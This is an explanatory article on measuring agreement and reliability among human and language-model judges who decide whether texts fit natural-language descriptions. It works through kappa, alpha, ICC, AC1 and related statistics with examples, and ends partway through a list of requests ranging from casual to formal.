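# How Reliably People and Language Models Judge Whether a Text Fits a Description

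## What it means to apply a description to a text

Researchers, companies and auditors often need to know whether a text fits a description in ordinary words, such as whether a product review complains about delivery or whether a chatbot's reply gives medical advice. For decades, trained readers did this by hand, sorting newspaper articles or speeches into categories, a method called content analysis. Language models now do much of this work, on collections far too large for any team of readers. Either way, the result is a count or a comparison built from many small judgments. Two readers can judge the same text differently, and so can two models, or one model on two occasions. Since the 1950s, social scientists have measured how often this happens, and language model researchers now study the same question.

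### Two careful readers

Take the description "mentions risk" and a paragraph, invented here, of the kind that companies publish in their annual reports:

> Sales in the northern region rose 6 percent. Two customers accounted for 41 percent of our revenue, and the contract with the larger of them ends in March. We expect to renew it on similar terms. We insure all our warehouses.

One careful reader answers yes because losing a customer of that size would hurt the company, the contract is about to run out, and an investor would take the second sentence as a warning. Another answers no because the writers never use the word "risk" or state that something might go wrong. They report a fact and a hope, and the reader infers the danger. Neither reader has missed anything. They disagree about what "mentions" means, in particular whether a text can mention what it only implies. A third reader might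 say yes because of the warehouses, since people buy insurance against losses, but the first reader might well reject that reason.

The description "is more formal" needs two texts:

> A. I'm afraid we can't approve your request this time.
>
> B. Pls note that we hereby decline yr request.

A reader who judges formality by vocabulary picks B, because "hereby" belongs to official letters, while one who judges by spelling and polish picks A, which has contractions but no clipped words. Formality depends on several features, and the meaning of the word doesn't determine how to weigh them. Some readers may also want to answer "neither", which they can't do if the question offers only A and B.

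A *predicate* is a description that a text or a pair of texts can satisfy or fail. A *judge* is the person, or the language model with its instructions, that applies the predicate. A *verdict* is one judge's answer for one text. The company paragraph is arguably a borderline text, meaning that competent judges who know all the facts could reasonably answer either way, but judges also disagree about texts that are not borderline.

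### The usual notation

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, give a compact way to write all this down. A predicate φ is a string of words. Its *denotation*, written ⟦φ⟧, is a function that maps each text in a collection X to 1 if the predicate is true of it and to 0 if not:

⟦φ⟧ : X → {0, 1}

In their example, φ is "discusses the U.S. Election", and the text "Is Georgia a swinging state this year?" gets a 1. The text contains no word for an election, so even this standard example requires an inference, similar to the one on which readers of the company paragraph disagreed.

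Judging a text against several predicates produces a row of zeros and ones, which ordinary statistical methods can analyze. Zhong and colleagues give each predicate a weight and add up the weights of those that are true. If "is in English" has weight −5 and "is sports-related" has weight 3, an English text about something else scores −5. If the judge calls that text sports-related, the score becomes −2. Their models make a text's probability proportional to *e* raised to its score, so this change multiplies the text's probability by *e*³, or about 20, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

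To compute ⟦φ⟧, Zhong and colleagues prompt a language model with the predicate and the text and ask whether the predicate is true of the text. They use Flan-T5-XL in the benchmark tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for queries that people had typed to ChatGPT, and GPT-4o mini for mathematics problems, but they write ⟦φ⟧ in every case. Because the symbol doesn't specify the judge, using it assumes that the map is the same whoever computes it. Adding a subscript *j* for the judge, as in ⟦φ⟧ⱼ(x), would remove this assumption, and the two readers of the company paragraph would then be represented by two functions that differ at one point. Zhong and colleagues note a similar assumption in earlier work on classifiers built from verbal descriptions, which, they write, implicitly assumes that a model understands the descriptions as humans do.

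Two earlier papers from the same group put people into the definition. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, worked with pairs, the form that "is more formal" requires. For a description *s*, their function h(x₁, x₀) equals 1 when humans consider x₁ more *s* than x₀, and a majority vote among crowdworkers, people paid small sums online for each task, settles what humans consider. Since such votes cost money, a model stands in for the crowd. It answers the question with the texts in both orders, and the estimate is

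ĥ = ½ (V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1)

where V is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A model that says yes to "A is more formal" and yes again to "B is more formal" contributes ½, a verdict for neither.

A year later, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, replaced the yes or no with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1, averaged over three crowdworkers. Suppose two of the three are sure that the company paragraph mentions risk and the third is sure that it does not. A majority vote gives 1, the average gives 0.67, and a prompted model may give another value. All three are called the predicate's truth, although they are different quantities. Zhong and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty in the 2022 paper, where they wrote that everyone agrees on what the number 7 means, but "there is no canonical way to interpret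 a natural language hypothesis".

A result in the 2023 paper hints at how wrong the assumption is in practice. Zhong and colleagues measured how much truer the predicate "has an informal tone" was of one set of test examples than of another. The difference was 0.08 based on crowdworkers' answers and 0.24 based on a model's. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the crowdworkers and the model read different halves of the data, and because the system had already selected predicates that scored well with the model on its half, which by itself inflates the model's figure.

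*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two panels of human raters. The model's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with those of three experts, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Carelessness does not seem to explain the crowdworkers' low correlations, because their combined ratings were reliable. The experts' scores also predicted those combined ratings no better than the model's did. Although these were graded scores of summaries rather than yes-or-no verdicts, they suggest that any claim that this model judges "as humans do" should specify which humans.

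### Where people use such judgments

The group's own purpose was to describe how two collections of text differ, for instance whether patients on one drug write reports that fit "mentions feelings of paranoia" more often than patients on another. The 2023 paper gathers 675 such problems. In content moderation, a filter checks each message against a policy and blocks those that fail. Rhodes and Singer (2026) note in *BMMS* that some filters on language model outputs can now take a new policy while running. In rubric grading, the subject of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge assesses the quality of a piece of work one stated criterion at a time. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models against more than 100 such rules by showing a judge each answer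 beside the rule. An auditor can search the transcripts of a model's conversations for those that fit a predicate such as "conceals an error from the user". Zhong and colleagues did something similar in 2024 when they sorted 2,048 queries from WildChat, a corpus of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, into categories defined by predicates.

An unreliable judge causes different problems in these settings. Somebody comparing two collections subtracts one rate from the other, so a judge who says yes too often, by the same amount for both, leaves the difference unchanged. A moderation filter acts on single messages, so the judge's errors don't cancel out. Checks against published rules fall somewhere in between. When Rhodes and Singer had two more judges re-score the same stored answers, one model's compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by as much as 0.22 across the three judges,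 but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Readers can use such a result to see which model follows the rules best, but it is an unreliable measure of how well any of them follows the rules.

Judges sometimes disagree about whether a text follows a rule because they interpret the rule differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged whether answers complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules. The researchers traced most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the rules, and few to oversight or error. In one case, about a home-school curriculum to suit a family's religious views, the judges disagreed about what counts as a scientifically factual and reliable answer.

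### Reliability

*Self-consistency* is how often one judge gives the same verdict when asked the same question again, asked a reworded question, or asked about an equivalent text. *Between-judge agreement* is how often different judges give the same verdict on the same text. The first two readers of the company paragraph could each be perfectly self-consistent and never agree with each other.

If their answers are independent, two judges cannot agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves on average. Suppose one judge says yes to a certain text on a fraction *p* of occasions and another on a fraction *q*. The first judge gives the same answer on two occasions with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the second with probability q² + (1 − q)². They agree with each other with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The average of the two self-consistencies exceeds this by (p − q)², which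 is never negative. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.6, the self-consistencies are 0.82 and 0.52, their average is 0.67, and the judges agree with each other 58 percent of the time. Even when *p* and *q* are equal, the judges agree with each other only as often as each repeats its own answer.

High self-consistency proves little by itself. A model that always picks the first sentence it reads will call A more formal than B every time, as long as A comes first. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of 21 models as judges, reports that models that give stable answers on repeated tests often have a severe bias towards one position.

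*Reliability* covers both kinds of sameness: it is the degree to which verdicts stay put when the judge, the wording or the occasion changes. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, divide it into stability, reproducibility and accuracy. Stability is roughly self-consistency, and reproducibility is what agreement between judges shows. Accuracy is a match with a trusted standard. Krippendorff, in *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, ranks reproducibility above stability as evidence and below accuracy, and then recommends it anyway, because trusted standards are rare and anyone who had one would hardly need the judges. (Accuracy in this sense sits close to what other writers call validity.)

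Hayes and Krippendorff require that the judges follow common instructions, work independently, and be of a kind common enough to find elsewhere. People in separate rooms are independent enough, but it is much less clear that separate language models are, since their developers may train them on similar data in similar ways. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with trusted labels. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the paper's formula, the three models carry about as much independent information as 1.4 judges.

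### Validity

*Validity* is the degree to which verdicts capture what the predicate is meant to capture. In their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity, because if judges contradict one another, some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the data. They add that agreement does not guarantee validity, since two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. For example, three judges who apply "mentions risk" by looking for the word "risk" will always say yes to "Our Risk Analytics division hired forty people". Their verdicts are perfectly reliable but wrong for an investor who wants to find dangers to the company, because the sentence mentions none.

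In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) withdrew a published claim because of this type of mistake. In the experiments, teams of three AI agents planned a trip, and one agent on each team had instructions that named the wrong city. In a later version of the study, showing every agent its teammates' messages raised the measured rate of "hallucination", or stating falsehoods, from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues took this to mean that the error was spreading. But the judge was instructed to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so when an agent caught the error and wrote that the booking record gave one city while the task gave another, the judge counted that as a hallucination.

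Rodrigues then had models from three companies relabel 1,832 saved outputs, separating wrong values that an output asserts from those it only attributes to someone else. The rate still rose by 0.20 when scored for mentions, but it changed by −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, when scored for assertions. Of the 50 outputs in which teammates had seen the wrong city, 49 attributed it to another source and none asserted it. The judges agreed about equally well on both questions. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.775 for mentions and 0.763 for assertions, so nobody could have used it to tell which question was the right one to ask. The result rests on only ten trials with shared messages, no person has yet checked the labels, and later trials with other judges gave small effects in both directions.

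Judges can also go wrong by reading a description too literally. OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm tells a model to acknowledge its lack of expertise and to offer only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges failed every answer they examined in one emergency because the answers explained how to perform CPR. The verdict is defensible as a reading of the rule, but it fails models for trying to prevent harm. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording.

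So a verdict is valid or invalid only relative to a purpose, which somebody has to specify. The 2022 paper avoids this question by defining truth as the majority vote of a crowd, but under that definition a majority can never be mistaken. The group's next paper shows why one might want to allow for mistaken majorities. In it, Zhong and colleagues concede that judging whether a patient's account "mentions psychedelics, such as LSD and shrooms" takes medical training, which the crowdworkers whose answers they averaged may not have had.

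## How agreement between judges is calculated

The simplest measure of agreement between judges is percent agreement, the share of texts on which two judges agree. It is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies, because judges would agree on some texts by chance even if they never read them, and the amount of chance agreement varies. Artstein and Poesio explain that it depends on the number of categories and on how common each one is. Two judges who pick at random agree half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three. If there are two categories and each judge puts 95 percent of texts into the same one without reading them, they will agree on about 90.5 percent of texts (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90 percent would be slightly worse than chance.

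### Correcting for luck

The usual correction is

(Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected from luck. The denominator is the largest possible gain over luck, and the numerator is the gain that the judges achieved. Perfect agreement gives 1, luck gives 0, and anything worse is negative.

Anyone can count Pₒ, but Pₑ has to come from a model of how the judges would answer if the texts had no influence on them, a point that *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) makes about the word "chance". Different models give different coefficients. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, applies to two judges who both judge every text, and it gives each judge a separate yes rate. If they say yes to shares p₁ and p₂ of the texts, then

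Pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Scott's pi, from 1955, uses the average of the two judges' rates for both judges. A coefficient from 1954, called S, treats every category as equally likely.

Artstein and Poesio compare S, pi and kappa on a made-up example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so their observed agreement is 0.70. One person uses the label "statement" 30 times and the other uses it 40 times. For kappa, Pₑ is therefore 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. Pi is about 0.34 and S is 0.40.

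### More judges, missing verdicts and scores

With three or more judges, some texts produce partial agreement. Joseph Fleiss dealt with this in 1971 by counting pairs of judges. If *n* judges read a text, and *y* of them say yes and *z* say no, the share of pairs that agree is

Pᵢ = [y(y − 1) + z(z − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

*Fleiss' kappa* replaces Pₒ with the average of Pᵢ over all texts. To estimate chance agreement, it pools all verdicts into one yes rate *p* and sets Pₑ = p² + (1 − p)². Suppose three judges read four texts, which receive 3, 2, 0 and 0 yes votes. All the judges agree on three texts, and one of the three pairs of judges agrees on the other, so the average Pᵢ is 0.83. Five of the twelve votes are yes, so Pₑ is 0.51 and kappa is 0.66. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalizes Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, because it pools the judges' yes rates.

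*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected from luck. For two judges, yes-or-no verdicts and no gaps, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, reduces this to

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

where *d* is the number of texts on which they disagree, *n* is the number of verdicts, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of noes and yeses. In Krippendorff's example, observers called Meg and Owen disagree on 4 of 10 items and give 14 noes and 6 yeses between them. Alpha is 1 − 19 × 4 / (14 × 6), or 0.095, although they agree 60 percent of the time.

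Alpha can also handle missing verdicts. It uses every pair of verdicts on the same text, weighted so that each verdict counts equally, and leaves out texts with only one verdict. It also works for rating scales, because the user chooses how heavily to penalize each kind of disagreement. In a larger example, four observers rate twelve items from 1 to 5, with 7 of the 48 ratings missing. If every disagreement has the same penalty, alpha is 0.743. If the penalty is the square of the difference between the two ratings, alpha rises to 0.849, because most of the disagreements are between neighboring ratings.

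With two judges, unordered categories and no missing ratings, alpha and Cohen's kappa are only roughly equal. Alpha pools the two judges' rates, as pi does, and adds a small correction for sample size. On the 100 utterances above, alpha would be 0.344 and kappa 0.348. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, treats the two as equal under these conditions.

For scores on a continuous scale, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) uses this version for three annotators:

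ICC = (MS_R − MS_E) / (MS_R + (k − 1) × MS_E)

Here *k* is the number of judges, MS_R (a "mean square") measures how far apart the texts' average scores lie, and MS_E measures the disagreement that remains after allowing for how high or low each judge scores overall. If one judge scores the formality of five texts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another scores them 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, this ICC is 1, the maximum, even though they never give any text the same score. The version for absolute agreement, which counts differences in level as error, gives 0.83. James lists six common versions, so an ICC is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. Some of the six are for the average of several judges' scores, which is normally more reliable than any one judge's.

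Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, matches statistics to study designs roughly as follows:

| Verdicts | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Two fixed judges, categories, every text judged by both | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more judges, categories, same number of verdicts per text | Fleiss' kappa |
| Missing verdicts, or a varying number of judges per text | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered ratings, such as 1 to 5 | Alpha with distances between ranks, or a weighted kappa for two judges |
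| Continuous scores | ICC for two judges, alpha with numerical distances for more |

Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban picked the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion across the field may differ.

### When almost every verdict is the same

Suppose two judges read 1,000 texts and agree on 900. They both say yes to 450 texts and no to another 450. In the 100 disagreements, each judge says yes to 50. Each judge therefore says yes half the time, so the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.5, and Cohen's kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.80.

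In another collection, the predicate is rare. The judges agree on yes for 20 texts and on no for 880, and again disagree 50 times each way. Each judge therefore says yes to 70 texts, or 7 percent. Pₑ is 0.07² + 0.93², or 0.8698, and kappa is 0.0302 / 0.1302, about 0.23.

The judges agree on 90 percent of the texts in both collections, but the amount of disagreement expected by chance differs. Judges answering at random at the same rates would disagree on 500 texts in the balanced collection and 130 in the lopsided one. The 100 actual disagreements are a fifth of the number expected by chance in the balanced collection, but more than three quarters of that number in the lopsided one.

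The low kappa for the lopsided collection reflects real disagreement about which texts satisfy the predicate. When one judge says yes to a text, the other confirms it only 20 times in 70, so a person who wants to find those texts has reason to worry. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox in 1990, and many researchers since have treated it as a defect of kappa.

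Panels of language models produce more extreme cases, including safety judges that agree almost completely but have an alpha near zero. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five models sort 6,675 prompts from collections of malicious requests by whether each asked for working software or for knowledge. On the 320 prompts from one collection, MalwareBench, the average agreement between pairs of judges was 0.989 and Fleiss' kappa was −0.006. Both figures would result if a single judge answered "knowledge" on nine prompts while the other four answered "software", and all five answered "software" on the rest. Kappa is slightly negative because no two judges gave the rare answer to the same prompt. MalwareBench may contain no requests for knowledge, in which case it can't show whether the judges would recognize one.

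Kappa can be high even when a category is rare. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, had three models look for six kinds of testing failure in 249 unsuccessful programs written by AI agents. One kind, changing the code after the last test, accounted for only 4.7 percent of verdicts, yet Fleiss' kappa was 0.880. Another, tests too weak to catch an error, accounted for 3.1 percent and had a kappa of 0.551. The kappa of 0.880 implies that pairs of judges agreed about 98.9 percent of the time, the same as on MalwareBench, but here the judges mostly gave the rare verdict to the same programs.

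### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is the *prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa*, or PABAK, which sets Pₑ to 0.5 regardless of how often the judges say yes. For yes-or-no verdicts, PABAK equals 2Pₒ − 1, the same as S, and is 0.80 for both collections. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) notes that PABAK depends only on observed agreement, so it adds no information to percent agreement. Scott objected to S because extra categories raise it even if nobody uses them. With 90 percent agreement, S is 0.80 for two categories but 0.89 for ten.

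The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed *AC1* in 2001. For two categories, with an average yes rate π, it uses

Pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

AC1's estimate of chance agreement cannot exceed 0.5, and it falls as the verdicts become more lopsided. For the rare predicate it is 0.13, which gives an AC1 of 0.885, higher than the 0.80 for the balanced collection. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 instead of kappa because one category dominates its data. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) also uses AC1 instead of kappa to compare models' judgments of search results with people's, and shows that kappa falls towards zero in lopsided groups where AC1 still varies. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

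The main objection to AC1, which *Multi-Label Agreement* takes from Vach and Gerke, is that it models chance agreement differently from kappa, and so estimates something else instead of correcting kappa's estimate. The last column of the following table shows how much this matters for two judges who never read the texts and say yes at random to 7 percent of them.

| | Balanced collection | Rare predicate | Answers at random, 7 percent yes |
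|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90 | 90 | 87 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on yes | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Agreement on no | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

An AC1 of 0.85 is hard to defend as a measure of reliability when the judges ignore the texts. Gwet assumes that only some verdicts are guesses, which may be reasonable for trained people who find most cases easy. The assumption works poorly for a language model that labels nearly every text "no".

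The last two rows of the table come from another remedy, which is to report agreement on yes and on no separately. If *a* is the number of shared yes verdicts, *d* the number of shared noes, and *b* and *c* the disagreements in each direction, the two figures are

agreement on yes = 2a / (2a + b + c)

agreement on no = 2d / (2d + b + c)

For the rare predicate, positive agreement is 0.29 and negative agreement is 0.95, so the judges agree much less about which texts fit the description than about which don't. This measure gives two numbers instead of one, and neither is corrected for chance agreement. Correcting either one for chance gives 0.23, which is kappa.

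Young and Moody propose that when one category takes up more than 95 percent of a collection, researchers should flag it and report observed agreement alongside or instead of kappa. Leaving out kappa seems unwise, because observed agreement can look high even when judges often disagree. On another of their collections, RedCode, average agreement was 0.850, which they count as strong, but one judge dissented from the other four on 60 of the 160 prompts. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports percent agreement, kappa and AC1, and concludes from percent agreement and AC1 that its two annotators were reliable throughout. Some of its kappas are exactly 0.000 because one annotator gave the same answer every time. Observed and expected agreement then both equal the rate at which the other annotator gives that answer, so kappa must be zero. This zero is not evidence against the annotator whose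 answers varied, but the other annotator's constant answers are also no evidence of an ability to tell the texts apart. Printing the four counts *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* would let readers calculate any of these statistics.

### When one judge is stricter

In both collections above, the disagreements split evenly. Suppose instead that judge A says yes and judge B says no in all 100 disagreements in the rare-predicate collection. A then says yes to 120 texts and B to only 20, so an auditor who counted violations would report six times as many with A as with B. Yet Cohen's kappa barely changes. It rises from 0.23 to 0.26 because judges with different yes rates would agree less often by chance. Pi, which uses the average of the two rates, stays at 0.23.

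Each judge's *yes rate*, the share of texts to which that judge says yes, is therefore the first figure to report beside any agreement coefficient. Young and Moody's five judges labeled between 60.6 and 73.7 percent of prompts as requests for software, a difference of 870 prompts, and Fleiss' kappa for the panel was 0.767. The strictest judge, Nemotron-3-Super, accounted for much of the disagreement, and kappa rose to 0.832 without it. A reader could not have learned from kappa alone that this judge differed from the rest mainly by saying no where they said yes.

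*McNemar's test*, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether a difference between two yes rates could be luck. It uses only the texts on which the judges disagree. If *b* is the number where only A says yes and *c* the number where only B does, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the judges are equally strict, each disagreement is as likely to fall one way as the other, like a coin toss, and χ² exceeds 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time. With 50 disagreements each way it is 0. With 65 and 35 it is 9, and with 100 and 0 it is 100. (When there are few disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly.)

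The test can't replace kappa. Judges who disagree 300 times in each direction also get a χ² of 0, because neither is stricter overall. In a very large collection, even tiny differences can pass the threshold. With 2,600 disagreements in one direction and 2,400 in the other among 100,000 texts, χ² is 8, but the yes rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points. The test also treats the texts as independent, which they may not be if many come from the same source. It can show that A says yes more often than B, but not which of them is right.

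### The conventional bands

The most common scale for interpreting kappa comes from the statisticians Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called values up to 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that they acknowledged the bands were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide.

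Krippendorff's thresholds for alpha are stricter. He counts data as reliable when alpha is at least 0.800, and accepts only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.800. These thresholds began as a working rule in a content analysis of the late 1960s, not as a mathematical result, and Krippendorff later offered them as a guideline in a textbook.

Other writers use different thresholds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a kappa above 0.6 as generally acceptable, though 0.6 is below Krippendorff's minimum. Caban argues that the Landis and Koch bands, which come from research on human raters, have no authority for AI judges, and proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 where a score decides whether a system may be deployed. Requiring higher agreement for more consequential decisions is sensible, but these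 thresholds are also conventions.

A band also doesn't show which coefficient was used. For the rare predicate, the same 1,000 pairs of verdicts are "fair" by kappa, "substantial" by PABAK and "almost perfect" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying Landis and Koch's words to AC1 for this reason. Artstein and Poesio report from earlier work that even the small difference between kappa and pi can put a result on the other side of 0.67. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty about which band a result belongs in. Even with 1,000 texts, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.13 to 0.33 around the kappa of 0.23, and 0.76 to 0.84 around the kappa of 0.80.

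In a later chapter on annotation, Artstein objects to using agreement only to accept or reject a scheme. A single coefficient can hide differences between judges, between easy and hard items, and between parts of a collection, and researchers often need to know about these differences.

### A coefficient that mostly describes the texts

All the coefficients so far compare at least two judges. Some researchers have borrowed statistics from educational testing to try to evaluate a single judge without correct answers. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested what these statistics measure.

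Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, such as the claim that a refrigerator's compressor raises the pressure of the vapor. Each answer contained a random selection of these claims, and Zhu replaced many of the missing ones with similar sentences that had different content. Zhu therefore knew which claims each answer contained without asking anyone to judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each answer contained each claim. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.72 percent of those verdicts were wrong.

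The main statistic was the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, KR-20, a measure of *internal consistency*, meaning how far the items on a test rise and fall together. For K items it is

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

where pⱼ is the share of answers that get a yes on item *j* and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals is about the sum of the items' own variances, and KR-20 is near 0. If answers that contain one claim tend to contain the others too, the totals spread out and the coefficient rises. With Zhu's correct verdicts, the items' variances sum to about 2.5 and the totals have a variance of about 4.7, which gives 10/9 × (1 − 2.5/4.7), or about 0.52.

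KR-20 was 0.5223 on Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts, which is what a judge that made no mistakes would have scored. A score this low is therefore not evidence that the model is a mediocre judge.

The two figures match closely partly by coincidence. Zhu calculated that KR-20 would have dropped to about 0.47 if the model's errors had been independent. Instead, the errors clustered in certain questions and answers, which offset the drop. With only 13 questions left in the analysis, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two figures runs from −0.073 to 0.074, so Zhu doesn't claim that errors leave KR-20 unchanged.

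Zhu's simulations give stronger evidence that KR-20 depends on how much the answers differ in quality, as well as on the judge's error rate. Zhu kept the error rate at 4.72 percent and changed only the variation in quality. Average KR-20 was 0.01 when all the answers had the same chance of containing each claim, and 0.68 when that chance ranged from 10 to 90 percent across answers. With the most varied answers, raising the error rate from 0 to 5 percent lowered KR-20 by only 0.04. A judge with a 20 percent error rate scored slightly higher on a more varied set of answers (0.457) than a judge with a 10 percent error rate did on a less varied set (0.451).

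The KR-20 formula adds up variation across answers and across items, but it has no term for variation across judges because there is only one judge. The judge's errors are mixed into the other terms, and no later calculation can separate them. KR-20 does measure whether the items on a checklist rank the answers consistently.

Two other borrowed statistics failed in similar ways. With a pass mark of five claims out of ten, the model's pass-or-fail decisions were right for 92.8 percent of the answers. A dependability index from generalizability theory, which divides variation in scores among its sources, was 0.600 for the model and 0.543 for the error-free verdicts. The Livingston-Lewis estimate of accuracy was 0.812 for the model and 0.781 for the error-free verdicts. That method treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger pool, so it counts chance variation in which claims appear on the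 checklist as error, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

Comparing the model's verdicts with the correct ones was much more informative. The model marked 10.4 percent of the missing claims as present (about 84 errors) and 0.1 percent of the present claims as missing (about 1 error). Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. A developer could rewrite those lines, and would know that the model lets too many answers pass.

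Zhu tested one model on artificial answers that repeat the checklist's claims word for word, which probably makes the task easier than real grading. Counting every verdict for the 30 unusable answers as an error raises the error rate from 4.72 to 18.3 percent. Neither point fixes the problem with KR-20, because its formula has no term for the judge, whatever the error rate.

This criticism applies only partly to kappa and related coefficients, because they compare verdicts from different judges and so take the judges' disagreement into account. But their values still depend on the collection of texts, as the fall from 0.80 to 0.23 showed. The ICC also depends on the collection, so even careful judges will get a low value if the texts differ little in formality. Zhu therefore asks researchers to describe how varied the texts are whenever they report a reliability coefficient, and to calculate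 it on correct verdicts as well if they have them.

When there are no correct verdicts to compare a judge's scores with, Zhu recommends rewording the judge's instructions and measuring how much the scores change. Repeating the same instructions is not enough. In a pilot with 20 answers, a judge gave identical scores on two runs, and the resulting agreement coefficient of 1.000 was uninformative.

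## Vague descriptions and borderline texts

Kappa and alpha count a disagreement the same way whether one judge misread the text or both read it carefully and chose different answers. Clarifying the question resolves some disagreements between careful judges, and supplying a missing fact resolves others, but some remain after both.

### Vagueness and its neighbors

Two judges may disagree about whether the text "The town hall went up in 1974" fits the predicate "describes an old building", even if both know the building's age and further research wouldn't help. The word "old" is *vague*, meaning that it has no sharp boundary, so some buildings are neither clearly old nor clearly not old. The judges can settle the disagreement only by deciding on a boundary, for example by counting everything built before 1950 as old.

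A description is *ambiguous* if it has two or more distinct readings. An American judge would say that "The quarterback threw for three touchdowns" fits the description "is about football", but a British judge who uses "football" to mean soccer would say it doesn't. Both readings are fairly sharp, and the judges would agree once they knew which sport the word referred to.

*Generality* differs from vagueness, though the two are often confused. A general predicate may be too broad to be useful, but its breadth alone gives judges no reason to disagree. "Mentions an animal" is true of texts about herons, beetles and whales, so a yes reveals little about a text. Judges who read "A heron stood by the lock" will still all say yes.

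Sometimes the description is clear enough but the text lacks context. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024) give the example of judging whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may know "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for fans of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no. A Dutch reader may know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. Guerdan and colleagues call this ambiguity, which they define as having too little information to identify a unique interpretation. Judges need to know who was speaking and to whom, and a better definition of "derogatory" would not help.

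A count of disagreements mixes all of these together, so a researcher who uses it to measure a rule's ambiguity will also pick up vagueness and missing context. One way to separate them is to supply the missing facts, then specify the intended reading, and see how much disagreement remains after each step. Guerdan and colleagues propose a similar approach as future work, with tools that measure how much uncertainty each improvement to an evaluation removes.

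### From casual to formal

Here are twelve versions of one request, each a small change from the one before:

1. hey can u send me the file
2. hey can you send me the file
3. Hey, can you send me the file?
4. Hi, can you send me the file?
5. Hi, could you send me the file?
6. Hello, could you send me the file?
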